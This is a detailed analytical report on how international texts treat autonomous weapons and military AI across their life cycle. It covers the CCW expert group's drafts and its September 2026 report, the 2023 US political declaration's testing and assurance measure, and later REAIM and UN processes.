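On 17 May, Sri Lanka (2023) suggested to the group that legal review could connect the stages by covering a weapon's entire life cycle, and that it should consider unintended harm from malfunctions, cyberattacks and programming errors. Under this approach, lawyers would examine the munition's target profile during design and again after trials, retraining or an accident. Two days later the group adopted a paragraph on legal review that covered only the four stages named in Article 36. The paragraph encouraged states to share good practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

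## Human judgement and control across the life cycle: the rolling text and the 2026 report

In 2020 a chair's paper applied human control to the life cycle of autonomous weapons, but the expert group never adopted it. The group's 2023 report extended only legal compliance to the whole life cycle. By December 2025 the group was working on a draft under which states should ensure human judgement and control "across the lifecycle" of these weapons. It completed its next substantive report on 4 September 2026. When the chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented that report the following week, he described control as a means of complying with the law and mentioned the life cycle only in connection with measures against risk.

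### How the draft developed

In den Bosch assembled the first rolling text, of July 2024, from proposals that states had made earlier that year and from the group's previous work. He divided it into numbered boxes. In the December 2025 version, Box I describes an autonomous weapon, Box II restates existing law, and Box III contains prohibitions and limits on use. Box IV lists measures for states to take before and after deployment, and Box V covers responsibility.

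| Version | Content on the human role and the life cycle |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | First version, a synthesis of states' proposals |
| 8 November 2024 | Measures that apply across the life cycle; separately, a prohibition on systems without context-appropriate control |
| 12 May 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", a term the chair asked delegations to explain |
| 18 December 2025 | The same term in Box III, and a clause in Box IV that extends it across the life cycle |
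| 5 June 2026 | Last rolling text before the draft report |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report, with numbered paragraphs in place of boxes |
| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft report |
| 4 September 2026 | Adopted report |

The entry for November 2024 follows the summary by Digital Watch. A prohibition on systems that lack context-appropriate control would have made control a condition of lawful use. The user of the vehicle-hunting munition imagined earlier would break that rule if nobody exercised enough control over it, even if it hit a tank in an empty field. The December 2025 version has no such prohibition and treats control as something states need in order to comply with other rules.

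The chair's term left room for disagreement about when people have to act. In May 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked delegations whether it reflected that people can sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. He also asked which features of the context should determine how much control is necessary and when.

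The argument in Australia's 2019 paper holds only if the answer to the chair's question about indirect control is yes. If earlier control counts, the commander who picks the road and the hour is controlling the munition's strike, and perhaps so is the engineer who set its matching threshold. Otherwise, somebody has to be able to act while the munition is circling. In den Bosch circulated a background paper to help delegations discuss the matter between sessions, but *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that they were still debating the meaning of the term in September.

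In den Bosch then moved "context-appropriate judgement and control" from Box II to Box III, directly before a list of measures that gave the term some content. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that he explained this and his other December changes to observers at an online meeting on 28 January 2026.

### Box III: control over use, and its reach into design

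Paragraph 6 of Box III provides that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. The sentence names nobody who has to provide it. Paragraph 7 does, since under it states "should ensure" such judgement and control through five measures, among others:

- **Chain of command:** a human assesses the legal obligations, in particular with regard to how the system identifies, selects and engages targets, and ethical considerations receive due regard.
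- **Effects:** the people responsible for using the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, for instance because they have limited the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- **Mission parameters:** the system cannot significantly change them without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- **Deactivation:** people can switch the system off in time, or it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
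- **Place and target:** the weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

The limits on targets, duration and area come from the six-state principles of 2022 by way of the 2023 report, and In den Bosch's version added a limit on the number of engagements. The restriction to military objects resembles what the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2023. The reference to ethics restores a subject that the six states had dropped from their draft articles.

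All five measures concern the weapon in use, but much of the work would have to happen earlier. A commander can choose the munition's perimeter on the morning of the attack, but by then it is too late to add a self-destruct mechanism, or to stop the software from learning in flight if engineers designed it to do so. An army that wants control over use therefore has to specify the necessary features when it orders the weapon.

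Under paragraph 8, the prohibitions, requirements and measures in Box III "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use" of autonomous weapons. This wording requires only that they be considered. An engineering team could consider a self-destruct mechanism, reject it as too heavy, record the reason and still comply, since paragraph 7 only recommends one. The prohibitions leave less freedom. If nobody could ever anticipate and limit a weapon's effects as the law requires, nobody could lawfully use it, and paragraph 8 would require designers to consider that at the outset.

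Paragraph 4 covered the early and late stages in more detail without using the term "life cycle". States "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. They could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy those weapons once they no longer needed them. The paragraph thus set a specific duty for retirement, which most life-cycle texts, including the guiding principles and the six-state list, do not mention by name. It was the only paragraph in the December version to use "shall", the usual verb in treaties.

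### Box IV: judgement and control "across the lifecycle"

Box IV opens by calling on states to take its measures "prior to potential deployment and as applicable throughout the entire life cycle". The words "as applicable" are sensible up to a point, because a ministry still studying the idea of a munition has no operators to train. But the box does not specify who decides whether a measure applies at a given stage. A ministry could conclude that testing for bias in the training images applies during development but not after a software update, unless the update's impact was significant enough to require a new review.

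The box then lists six measures, which cover legal reviews, reviews of modified weapons, judgement and control, an understanding of what the weapon can do, and steps against two kinds of bias. Under the third, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control across the lifecycle". This clause comes closer to Australia's system of control than any other in the text of the GGE on LAWS.

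The word "across" allows two readings of the clause. It can mean, as Australia claimed in its paper, that the controls people apply at each stage *add up to* human control of the weapon, in which case thorough testing might make up for an operator who does little. It can also mean that each stage needs enough judgement and control of its own, so that a strong stage could not compensate for a weak one. A government that favoured either reading could have accepted the clause.

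In the rest of the December draft, life-cycle control supplements control over use, which makes it harder to argue that the first can compensate for a lack of the second. Box III still recommends that a human assess the legal obligations and that the people responsible for use be able to control the effects. A ministry could not meet those recommendations just by testing its munition for three years.

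It is also unclear what counts as appropriate to the context at a stage when nobody knows the context. Engineers setting the munition's threshold can only assume a range of conditions, such as open country in daylight, and design for those. Their decision remains appropriate only if commanders later stay within that range, so the engineers have to document the range and the commanders have to read the document. Box IV partly provides for this in its fourth measure, which says that testing and training should ensure that the chain of command and the operators understand the system's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects.

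The rolling text names no sponsor for any of its clauses, and nothing in the wording of this one points to Australia in particular. The November 2024 version already mentioned both the life cycle and context-appropriate control in separate places, so a drafter could have combined them to make the new clause. The chair's 2020 paper was an earlier precedent. Australia was among the states that had sent comments for that paper, so it may have influenced the clause indirectly.

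### Box V: responsibility for more than use

The last life-cycle clause expands guiding principle (b). In the 2019 principle, humans retain responsibility for decisions on the *use* of weapons. Under the first paragraph of Box V, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible and accountable at all times "for their decisions with regard to LAWS", and this "should be considered across the entire life cycle".

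A decision with regard to an autonomous weapon can be made by an engineer who sets a threshold, a tester who chooses the weather for a test, or an official who decides to buy the weapon. The wording therefore covers people whom the 2019 principle did not clearly include.

Under the paragraph, people are accountable only "in accordance with applicable international law". That law has developed rules for those who order or commit war crimes. Its rules are much less developed for a data team that labelled images carelessly but without criminal intent. A careless engineer might be answerable to an employer or a domestic court, but the paragraph would not create new liability in international law.

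Later in the box, two practices from the six-state principles appeared in a stronger form. The rolling text provided that states "must" have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations. As in 2022, this covered only suspected violations, so it left out cases such as a strike that hit the right lorry for the wrong reason.

| December 2025 clause | What it attaches to the stages | Force | Stages |
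|---|---|---|---|
| III.8 | Prohibitions, requirements and measures on use | Must take into account | Design, development and use |
| IV, opening | Reviews, testing, training, steps against bias | Should, as applicable | Before deployment and the entire life cycle |
| IV.3 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Should ensure | The life cycle, with no stages named |
| V.1 | Responsibility and accountability | Should consider | The entire life cycle |

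### From rolling text to draft report

Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 in early 2026. At the end of the March session, according to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said the group could either put the elements into the conclusions of its report or annex them, as it had annexed the guiding principles in 2019. He did not then intend to include recommendations, and wanted to leave the next steps to the Convention's review conference in November.

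The draft report that he circulated on 7 July put the elements into the conclusions. In an August working paper, ICRC (2026) defended its characterisation of autonomous weapons and its four paragraphs of prohibitions (31 to 34), the last of which covered manufacture and transfer.

The July draft also included provisions to ensure that the systems are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement that Bonnie Docherty delivered on 1 September. Flávio Soares Damico had proposed much the same requirement in his draft of May 2023, but it failed that year, and the December 2025 rolling text did not include it. It was among the July draft's most useful provisions for the life cycle, because testers can measure reliability and engineers can design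 the software to record what it does.

Docherty urged states to adopt the July draft as it was or in a stronger form. She particularly wanted to keep paragraph 36, on human control and judgement, with its restrictions on scale, targets, time and space. She also recommended attaching "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In the rolling text's phrase, "human judgement and control", the adjective can apply to both nouns. If the order were changed to "control and human judgement", it would apply only to "judgement", and a government could argue that software may exercise the control.

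### The last week

The final session opened on Monday 31 August. Delegations spent that day and part of Tuesday on the characterisation before turning to what the chair called the human element. One delegation, unidentified in a United Nations transcript, argued for keeping human control in the text because states would otherwise struggle to establish who was legally responsible if an attack violated humanitarian law. It preferred the original version of paragraph 36 but was willing to accept a revised one with an Irish amendment.

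On Thursday 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. That morning's transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records his explanation of the changes and the first reactions. He had deleted the old paragraph 34 because some delegations would not accept "shall", which implied a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He suggested that the subject could return in future negotiations.

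Austria identified this as the paragraph on manufacturing and regretted its loss, as did Belgium and Brazil. Armenia would have liked the report to address the transfer of autonomous weapons and the risk of their diversion to other users. None of the four threatened to block the report over these omissions.

The deletion mattered more to life-cycle regulation than a vague reference to the life cycle would have, because it removed the only duty the December draft had attached to stockpiling, transfer and destruction. The prohibitions on use remained, but a state could manufacture and store a munition without contravening the revised elements, even if it could never lawfully launch it. Parties to Additional Protocol I would still have to review the munition. The 2023 report had the same gap, which the ICRC criticised at the time.

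All six sponsors of the 2022 principles spoke that morning, each for itself.

| State | View of the revised draft | Request or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Broadly supportive; a firm basis for consensus | Would comment on the human role in an informal meeting |
| Canada | Able to accept it as presented | Only strictly necessary changes |
| Japan | Broadly supportive | Had some preferences, but put finishing in time first |
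| Republic of Korea | Ready in general to accept it as it stood | Only truly critical changes |
| United Kingdom | Clearer and more concise than before | Still studying it; it had to be legally and operationally sound |
| United States | The overall approach was balanced | Accurate statements of law, clearly separated from everything else |

The United States had the most substantial reservation. It wanted the report to state legal principles correctly and to identify anything that was not law, and it pointed out that the states taking part were parties to different treaties. This was consistent with the approach it had taken with the other sponsors in 2022 and 2023. It still said the draft was a sufficient basis for further work.

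None of the six mentioned the life cycle in that meeting. Australia called the role of the human a key aspect of the text but saved its comments for an informal discussion, which the chair had scheduled for that evening to cover all the paragraphs on lawful use and human control. Several delegations regarded those paragraphs as a package in which a change to one affected the rest. Delegations settled this part outside the formal sessions, so the final wording is difficult to attribute to any one of them.

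Work continued through Friday. According to a United Nations transcript of that day's formal meeting, the chair explained the characterisation and then announced that the group would "stop the clock" and reconvene at half past seven. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group adopted the report that evening.

Paragraph numbers roughly show how much delegations removed near the end. On Thursday the chair explained a change to paragraph 47, which was still among the elements. On Friday Türkiye cited paragraph 46 as part of the recommendations, which follow the elements. Delegations had therefore deleted or merged at least two paragraphs in little more than a day.

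Austria later complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

### What the group adopted

In den Bosch summarised the result for the committee preparing the review conference. The transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, includes his list of the agreed elements: a characterisation; a restatement of the law with prohibitions and regulations; a requirement of control and human judgement, with measures specifying how people exercise them; risk measures "relevant at various stages of the life cycle"; and measures on responsibility and accountability.

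| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | Weapons and components "operating together" |
| The human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Law that the human role serves | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict |
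| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | States shall refrain, if the weapon cannot be used lawfully | Deleted |
| Legal reviews | Should | Must |
| Capabilities and effects | States should ensure that commanders and operators understand them | People must be able to understand use and anticipated effects |
| Life cycle | Judgement and control, reviews, testing, training, responsibility | Risk measures at various stages |

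In the right-hand column, the characterisation comes from the report, as EJIL: Talk! quotes it. The rest relies on the chair's presentation and on what delegations said about the text in the last two days. On this evidence, the text still required control but no longer tied it to the life cycle. In separate items on his list, the chair linked control and human judgement to legal compliance, and the life cycle to mitigating risk. He did not present control across the life cycle as something the group had agreed.

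That arrangement resembles the 2019 guiding principles, which also used the phrase "various stages" and dealt with risk separately from the human role. After seven years of drafting, the group had strengthened the requirement of control but had returned to the modest phrase "various stages", which again lets a state choose which stages to include.

The qualifier "context-appropriate" also appears to be gone. The chair and Türkiye both spoke of "control and human judgment", where "human" modifies only "judgment". Docherty had asked for the opposite. The 2023 report had likewise referred to "control" without calling it human, so the wording returned to language that no party had blocked. It also suits governments that prefer "judgement", as the United States has since 2012.

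Removing "context-appropriate" may not favour either side. The qualifier meant that control had to fit the circumstances, which could require more control near a village but also gave states a reason to exercise less in open desert or at sea. Without it, the text requires control, but states must infer how much from the law and the listed measures.

A small change to the legal standard points in the same direction. Docherty had welcomed a phrase about applicable international law, "in particular IHL", because it recognised other relevant areas, such as human rights law. The chair then aligned the text with the Convention's preamble, which refers to international law applicable in armed conflict. The new phrase can still include human rights law, which continues to apply in war, but it no longer implies that law beyond the law of war is relevant. It also fits poorly with design and testing,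 which mostly take place in peacetime.

The new characterisation creates a different problem for any life-cycle duty. Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, points out that engineers normally design functionally integrated components, such as a launcher and its missile, to make a weapon work. Components that merely operate together can form a much looser network. One sensor may detect a vehicle, another may confirm it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. Sari concludes that which combination counts as an autonomous weapon can change with the circumstances, and that states may not be able to determine this in advance. The chair, however, considered the new phrase equivalent to the old one and easier for delegations to interpret consistently.

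If Sari is right, a combination that forms for a single strike has no design stage of its own, though each component has one, possibly in different decades and under different ministries. Suppose the imagined munition takes its target from a border camera that a civilian agency bought to count lorries. Different engineers tested each device, but perhaps nobody tested them together. Measures at various stages of the life cycle would then need another rule about who assesses the combination, and when.

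Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judges that the report does not reflect all the group's progress but is a sufficient foundation for negotiations. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, is harsher, reporting that wording on human control and protection had dropped out after three years of talks. Several formulations did drop out, but the requirement of control remained in the chair's account of the text.

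Russia told the preparatory committee that human control was important for complying with humanitarian law, but that states should decide its forms and methods. It also saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The report gave Russia little to object to, because it required control in general terms and allowed a choice of stages. Austria, by contrast, argued from the same text that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would resolve nothing, and that the agreed elements should become the basis for negotiating a protocol.

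### The Seventh Review Conference

The expert group had made two recommendations to the review conference, although the chair had earlier been reluctant to include any. It asked the Convention's parties to consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to future discussions, and to decide by consensus how the group should continue. Endorsement would give the elements the political backing of all the parties, much as it had for the guiding principles in 2019, but would not make them legally binding.

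The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST, the United States and Russia, among other military powers, opposed a mandate and so prevented one under the consensus rule. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

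The parties agreed instead that the expert group should draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework after the group has finished drafting and recommended one or the other. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

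The new mandate reopens choices about the life-cycle clauses that the September report had settled only provisionally. Delegations can restore the reference to control across the life cycle or keep the narrower formula about risk. They will also have to choose verbs before they know whether the instrument will be binding, the difficulty that led In den Bosch to delete the paragraph on manufacture and transfer.

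## Testing and assurance across the life cycle: the 2023 US political declaration

While the expert group negotiated by consensus in Geneva, the United States also promoted non-binding norms outside the Convention, where no other state could block them. Its 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* covers all kinds of military AI, and any state can endorse it. Under one of its measures, states should test and assure these systems "across their entire life-cycles". That wording comes almost unchanged from ethics principles that the US Defense Department adopted in February 2020.

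### From The Hague to the revised text

The State Department issued the first version of the declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023) quotes Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, who invited all states to join in "implementing international norms". The same day, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) traced the plan's motivation to the expert group's meetings. The association, an independent American organisation, considered the plan an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons.

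The February version had twelve measures, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces. The November version has ten, lettered A to J. The table compares the two versions with each other and with the five American principles of 2020 (Responsible, Equitable, Traceable, Reliable and Governable).

| November measure | Stages it names | Change from February | Closest 2020 principle |
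|---|---|---|---|
| A. Armed forces adopt and implement principles | Development, deployment, use | States no longer have to publish them | None |
| B. Legal reviews and other steps towards lawful use | Use | Adds using AI to protect civilians better | None |
| C. Senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Development, deployment | Adds "effectively and appropriately" | None |
| D. Less unintended bias | None | "Deliberate" steps become "proactive" | Equitable |
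| E. Appropriate care by personnel | Development, deployment, use | Drops "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Responsible |
| F. Auditable methods, data and documents | Development | Limits the audience to a state's own defence personnel | Traceable |
| G. Training for users and those who approve use | Use | Adds automation bias | Traceable, in part |
| H. Well-defined uses | Design | None | Reliable and Governable |
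| I. Testing and assurance | The entire life cycle | Monitoring becomes one possible method | Reliable |
| J. Safeguards against failure | Deployed systems | Design requirements become examples | Governable |

The November revision removed the February text's strongest statement about human control, under which states were to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The word "control" now appears only in the phrase "command and control". The revision also removed the reference to human judgement from measure E, so the declaration is now more about how people build, test and manage AI than about which decisions they must make themselves.

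The later version also dropped the February version's call for discussions on how to apply the practices when states export military AI. A sale is one of the points in a system's life cycle where knowledge of its limits is most easily lost.

### An American clause

Under Measure I, states should ensure that the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI "are subject to appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance". The measure goes back beyond the 2020 principles to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* of October 2019, which recommended five principles with the same names. The board, an independent committee of advisers to the Pentagon, produced the document after a 15-month study. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives the version the department adopted.

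| Element | Advisers' proposal, October 2019 | Adopted principle, February 2020 | Declaration, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "explicit, well-defined uses" | "explicit, well-defined uses" (measure H) |
| Qualities | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Activity | "tested and assured" | "testing and assurance" | "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" |
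| Setting | "within that domain of use" | "within those defined uses" | "within their well-defined uses" |
| Stages | "across their entire life cycle" | "across their entire life-cycles" | "across their entire life-cycles" |
| Verb | Should | Will | Should ensure |

This wording comes from a 2020 American principle. Apart from changing the verb, the declaration mainly adds "appropriate and rigorous". The spelling also suggests this source, because measure I keeps the principle's hyphen in "life-cycle", while the declaration's opening paragraph has "life cycle" without one.

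In a commentary with the same title as the declaration, Steene and Jenks (2023) confirm the connection for a neighbouring measure. They derive measure D, on bias, from the principle called Equitable, and note how similar it is to a NATO principle. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the declaration, but Chris Jenks, a legal adviser in the US Army, did not.

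The idea may have reached the Pentagon from civilian policy. The Defense Innovation Board explains in its supporting document that it chose the label "traceable" to align with the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the United States had approved in May 2019. Those principles also call for AI systems to be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle. The advisers therefore had a civilian precedent that named the same three qualities.

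Australia had opportunities to influence the board's study, but these do not show that it did. It presented its system of control seven months before the board reported. Unnamed officials from close partner nations belonged to a working group that assisted the study, and the supporting document lists Australia among eleven countries with which the United States had bilateral arrangements on testing. However, the board based its case for life-cycle testing on the Pentagon's long experience of testing weapons and on commercial software practice, and neither the board nor the declaration adopted Australia's central claim about human control.

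The six-state joint principles of 2022 share more with the declaration, including legal reviews, rigorous testing, training and measures against automation bias. But the United States co-sponsored them, so the overlap may reflect what it wanted in both texts. Borrowing from Geneva is easier to see in the declaration's opening paragraph, which refers to a "responsible human chain of command and control". The 2019 guiding principles use the same words in a slightly different order.

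The documented influence is that of the declaration on Australia, whose defence department presents its 2026 AI policy as a way of implementing the declaration and other commitments.

### What assurance adds to testing

*Testing* means putting a system through trials and recording what it does. *Assurance* is the wider work of using tests and other evidence to establish justified confidence that the system will perform safely and as intended in the conditions it is meant for. Suppose the vehicle-hunting munition imagined earlier finds the right lorry in every trial. The officials responsible for assurance would still have to establish that the trials resembled the roads where the army will use it, that the data team had documented its training images, and that the manufacturer delivered the software version used in the trials.

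Assurance is different from control. A thoroughly assured munition might have no radio link, so nobody could abort its attack. Operators might also be able to abort an attack by a munition that has had no assurance, such as tests of how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. Measure I concerns only assurance, so a state could satisfy it without requiring anyone to supervise an attack.

A legal review also assesses whether forces could use the weapon lawfully. If a munition reliably attacked every wheeled vehicle, civilian or military, as its makers intended, its performance would be assured, but a competent reviewer should reject it. Reviewers still depend on assurance for much of their evidence.

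Steene and Jenks read "appropriate" and "rigorous" as a sliding scale, on which states test a system more strictly the more serious its failure would be. The Pentagon's advisers had gone further, suggesting that perhaps no assurance is required where nobody's life, well-being or property is at risk. This is sensible for low-risk software, such as a program for booking meeting rooms, but the ministry that wants a system also judges how serious its failure would be.

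The advisers warned in their supporting document that the "domain of use", the conditions within which testers vouch for a system, can be very difficult to define for some kinds of machine learning. Systems that work separately could also fail in combination. Engineers might test a munition's software, a drone that supplies it with pictures and a program that assigns targets, and find that each works, but the three could still fail when used together. The Defense Innovation Board conceded that testing all such combinations realistically "may in fact be impossible". It recommended smaller tests in sequence throughout a system's life, instead of one fixed master plan, and warned that this would make the cost of sustaining a system harder to estimate.

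The advisers' term, "robustness", was better than the department's replacement, "effectiveness", because a robust system keeps working when conditions are unfamiliar or an enemy interferes. By changing the word and confining tests to defined uses, the department made it easier to pass a munition that works on a clear day over open country but fails once an opponent paints false markings on its lorries. States can avoid this by including enemy deception in the definition of the intended use, but the declaration does not specify that they should.

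### Systems that keep learning

The second sentence of measure I has no counterpart in the 2020 principle. It concerns *self-learning* or continuously updating systems, which keep changing after they enter service. States should make sure that these changes have not weakened any "critical safety features", for instance by monitoring the systems.

Ordinary testing assumes that the system in the field is the one that passed the test. If the munition's software adjusted itself after every flight, the version over the road in March would not be the one that testers approved in January. Lawyers who approved the weapon in January could not have examined what it learned afterward either. The advisers suggested in 2019 that such systems would need checks while they run, and noted that this could have substantial policy implications for systems that require weapons reviews.

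The supporting document describes two ways to monitor a system's behaviour. Engineers could automatically give the system hypothetical cases at intervals and store its answers, creating a record that would show whether its behaviour was drifting. Troops could also review its performance after each deployment. However, small systems have little room to store the data, and a munition that destroys itself also destroys its records unless it has already transmitted them.

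Many systems do not learn in use because their makers freeze the software before delivery, but the same difficulty returns when the makers update it. The Defense Innovation Board notes that adding new data to an existing model ultimately creates a new model, and that without automatic checks on the data, the Pentagon would risk accumulating errors across many applications. An army most needs those checks when it updates software quickly during a war, which is also when it has the least time to run them.

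The February version of the declaration required a monitoring process for systems of this kind, while the November version required states to ensure that safety features had not degraded and gave monitoring as an example of how to do so. The change gives states more freedom but is arguably more demanding, since a state that carefully monitors its munition while the safety features degrade has met the February requirement but not the November one.

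Neither version defines a critical safety feature. The abort function and the self-destruct timer would presumably qualify. But a ministry might class the ability to tell a school bus from an armoured carrier as performance rather than safety, and then only the general requirement of lifelong testing would apply to it. The expert group's rolling text of December 2025 was stricter on one point, as it did not allow a system to significantly change its mission parameters through machine learning without human intervention.

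### From weapons to payroll

The declaration covers "military AI capabilities". The phrase includes weapons, but also software that helps commanders make decisions, combines intelligence from many sources, manages finance and payroll, or selects people for recruitment and promotion. Steene and Jenks insist that it is not a euphemism for autonomous weapons. The scope, like the clause, follows the American principles, which apply to both combat and non-combat functions.

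This wider scope explains some of the wording. Measure D refers to "unintended" bias because some bias is deliberate. For example, an army short of air defence officers might build promotion software that favours them. The commentary also goes beyond attack for its example of a safeguard under measure J, which is the automatic system that destroys a space launch vehicle faster than a person could when something goes wrong.

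Practices that run through the whole life cycle suit such systems better than rules about the moment of attack. A planning aid that ranks roads by the risk of ambush involves no launch or target. Hundreds of officers may consult it over several years, and although they can reject its advice, they cannot check the data behind it. Requiring a human decision would achieve little, because the officers already make one. It matters more whether the designers chose suitable data, whether testers found the conditions in which the rankings go wrong, and whether anyone noticed when the enemy changed tactics. The treaty duty to review new weapons would not normally cover such a tool, so testing and assurance may be the only scrutiny it gets.

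Decision aids are also among the hardest systems to assure. After a strike, investigators can examine the wreck to see whether the target was a lorry. But if a planning aid predicts an ambush and the convoy takes another road, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The Pentagon's advisers identified this lack of a "ground truth" to compare outputs with, and added that checking the new data entering such a system may also be infeasible.

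The declaration's wide scope makes its measures vague, because each has to fit both a payroll program and a munition. It contains nothing as specific as the expert group's agreement in May 2023, between the declaration's two versions, that states should when necessary limit an autonomous weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation.

### Endorsements and a suspended process

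Thirty-two states had joined the declaration by 1 November 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements. Vergun put the number at 47 later that month in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. It had reached 54 by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

All six sponsors of the joint principles took part in the declaration. The United States wrote it, and Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom appear in the U.S. State Department's (2023) list of endorsing states. Canada agreed to chair a working group of those states, and Australia counts the declaration among its commitments. India, Israel and Russia were not on the November list.

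The endorsers also included governments that disagree with Washington about a treaty, such as Ireland and Austria. Austria, a leading advocate of binding rules on autonomous weapons, was to chair a working group. These governments could join without weakening their case because the declaration is "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere. According to Steene and Jenks, it does not add to or change the endorsing states' legal obligations. The endorsers commit that they "will" implement the measures and release appropriate information about how they do so. This wording is firmer than the "should" used in the measures themselves, but the commitment is still only political.

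The State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries on 19 and 20 March 2024, and the endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The process has since stalled. *AI in the Military Domain* (Just Security, July 2026) reported that the United States "has suspended its efforts" on the declaration, despite considerable support among like-minded states.

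The suspension is not a withdrawal, and it leaves other states' endorsements in place. But the government has stopped convening the discussions that the declaration relied on to refine its measures and share practice. Without them, the endorsing states lose their main opportunity to agree on what "appropriate and rigorous" testing involves.

US domestic policy has meanwhile shifted towards faster adoption of AI. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that directs national security agencies to speed up adoption and revokes some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum retains some oversight. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that it directs the military to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain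 of command.

A month earlier, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the defence department had announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks. Companies often revise such products, so the need to assure software that keeps changing has become more pressing since 2023, regardless of the declaration's status.

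The administration has not given up political understandings on military AI altogether. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That agreement concerns the moment of decision, so it is closer to the nuclear measure that disappeared from the declaration than to measure I.

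### The life cycle at the REAIM summits and the United Nations

The summit series that began in The Hague outlasted the American initiative launched there. Further summits took place in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in February 2026, and Kenya plans to host a fourth in Nairobi in April 2027. The clearest use of life-cycle language from this process is in the *Strategic Guidance Report* (2025) by GC REAIM, the expert commission that accompanies the summits. Its section on "The AI System Lifecycle" appears in a chapter on military and technological foundations, between the discussions of AI's technical characteristics and its military uses. The section uses the life cycle to explain the technology and does not yet attach duties to it.

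The General Assembly tied life-cycle language to law in Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, on AI in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Paoli, 2025) notes that the resolution recognises both the opportunities and the risks. The resolution also refers to all stages of the life cycle of military AI, and affirms that international law applies throughout them to the matters it governs. This is closer to the expert group's 2023 sentence on compliance than to the American clause on assurance, since a government can accept that the law applies at every stage without agreeing to test anything.

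The Netherlands and South Korea, both hosts of REAIM summits, sponsored a later resolution, 80/58, which led to informal exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Over thirteen sessions, participants used the life cycle as an agenda, working through "every stage of the technology's life-cycle", according to Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026), before turning to subjects such as nuclear weapons and cyber operations. They agreed that further exchanges were needed but reached no consensus on where to take them.

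The United States did not attend. It had voted against the resolution, arguing that deciding the future of AI at the United Nations would violate national sovereignty. Russia had also voted against it but attended. China had voted in favour and supported a new UN process. Just Security reports that most of the states present wanted such a process, and that some suggested it focus on specific topics such as how to design responsible systems.

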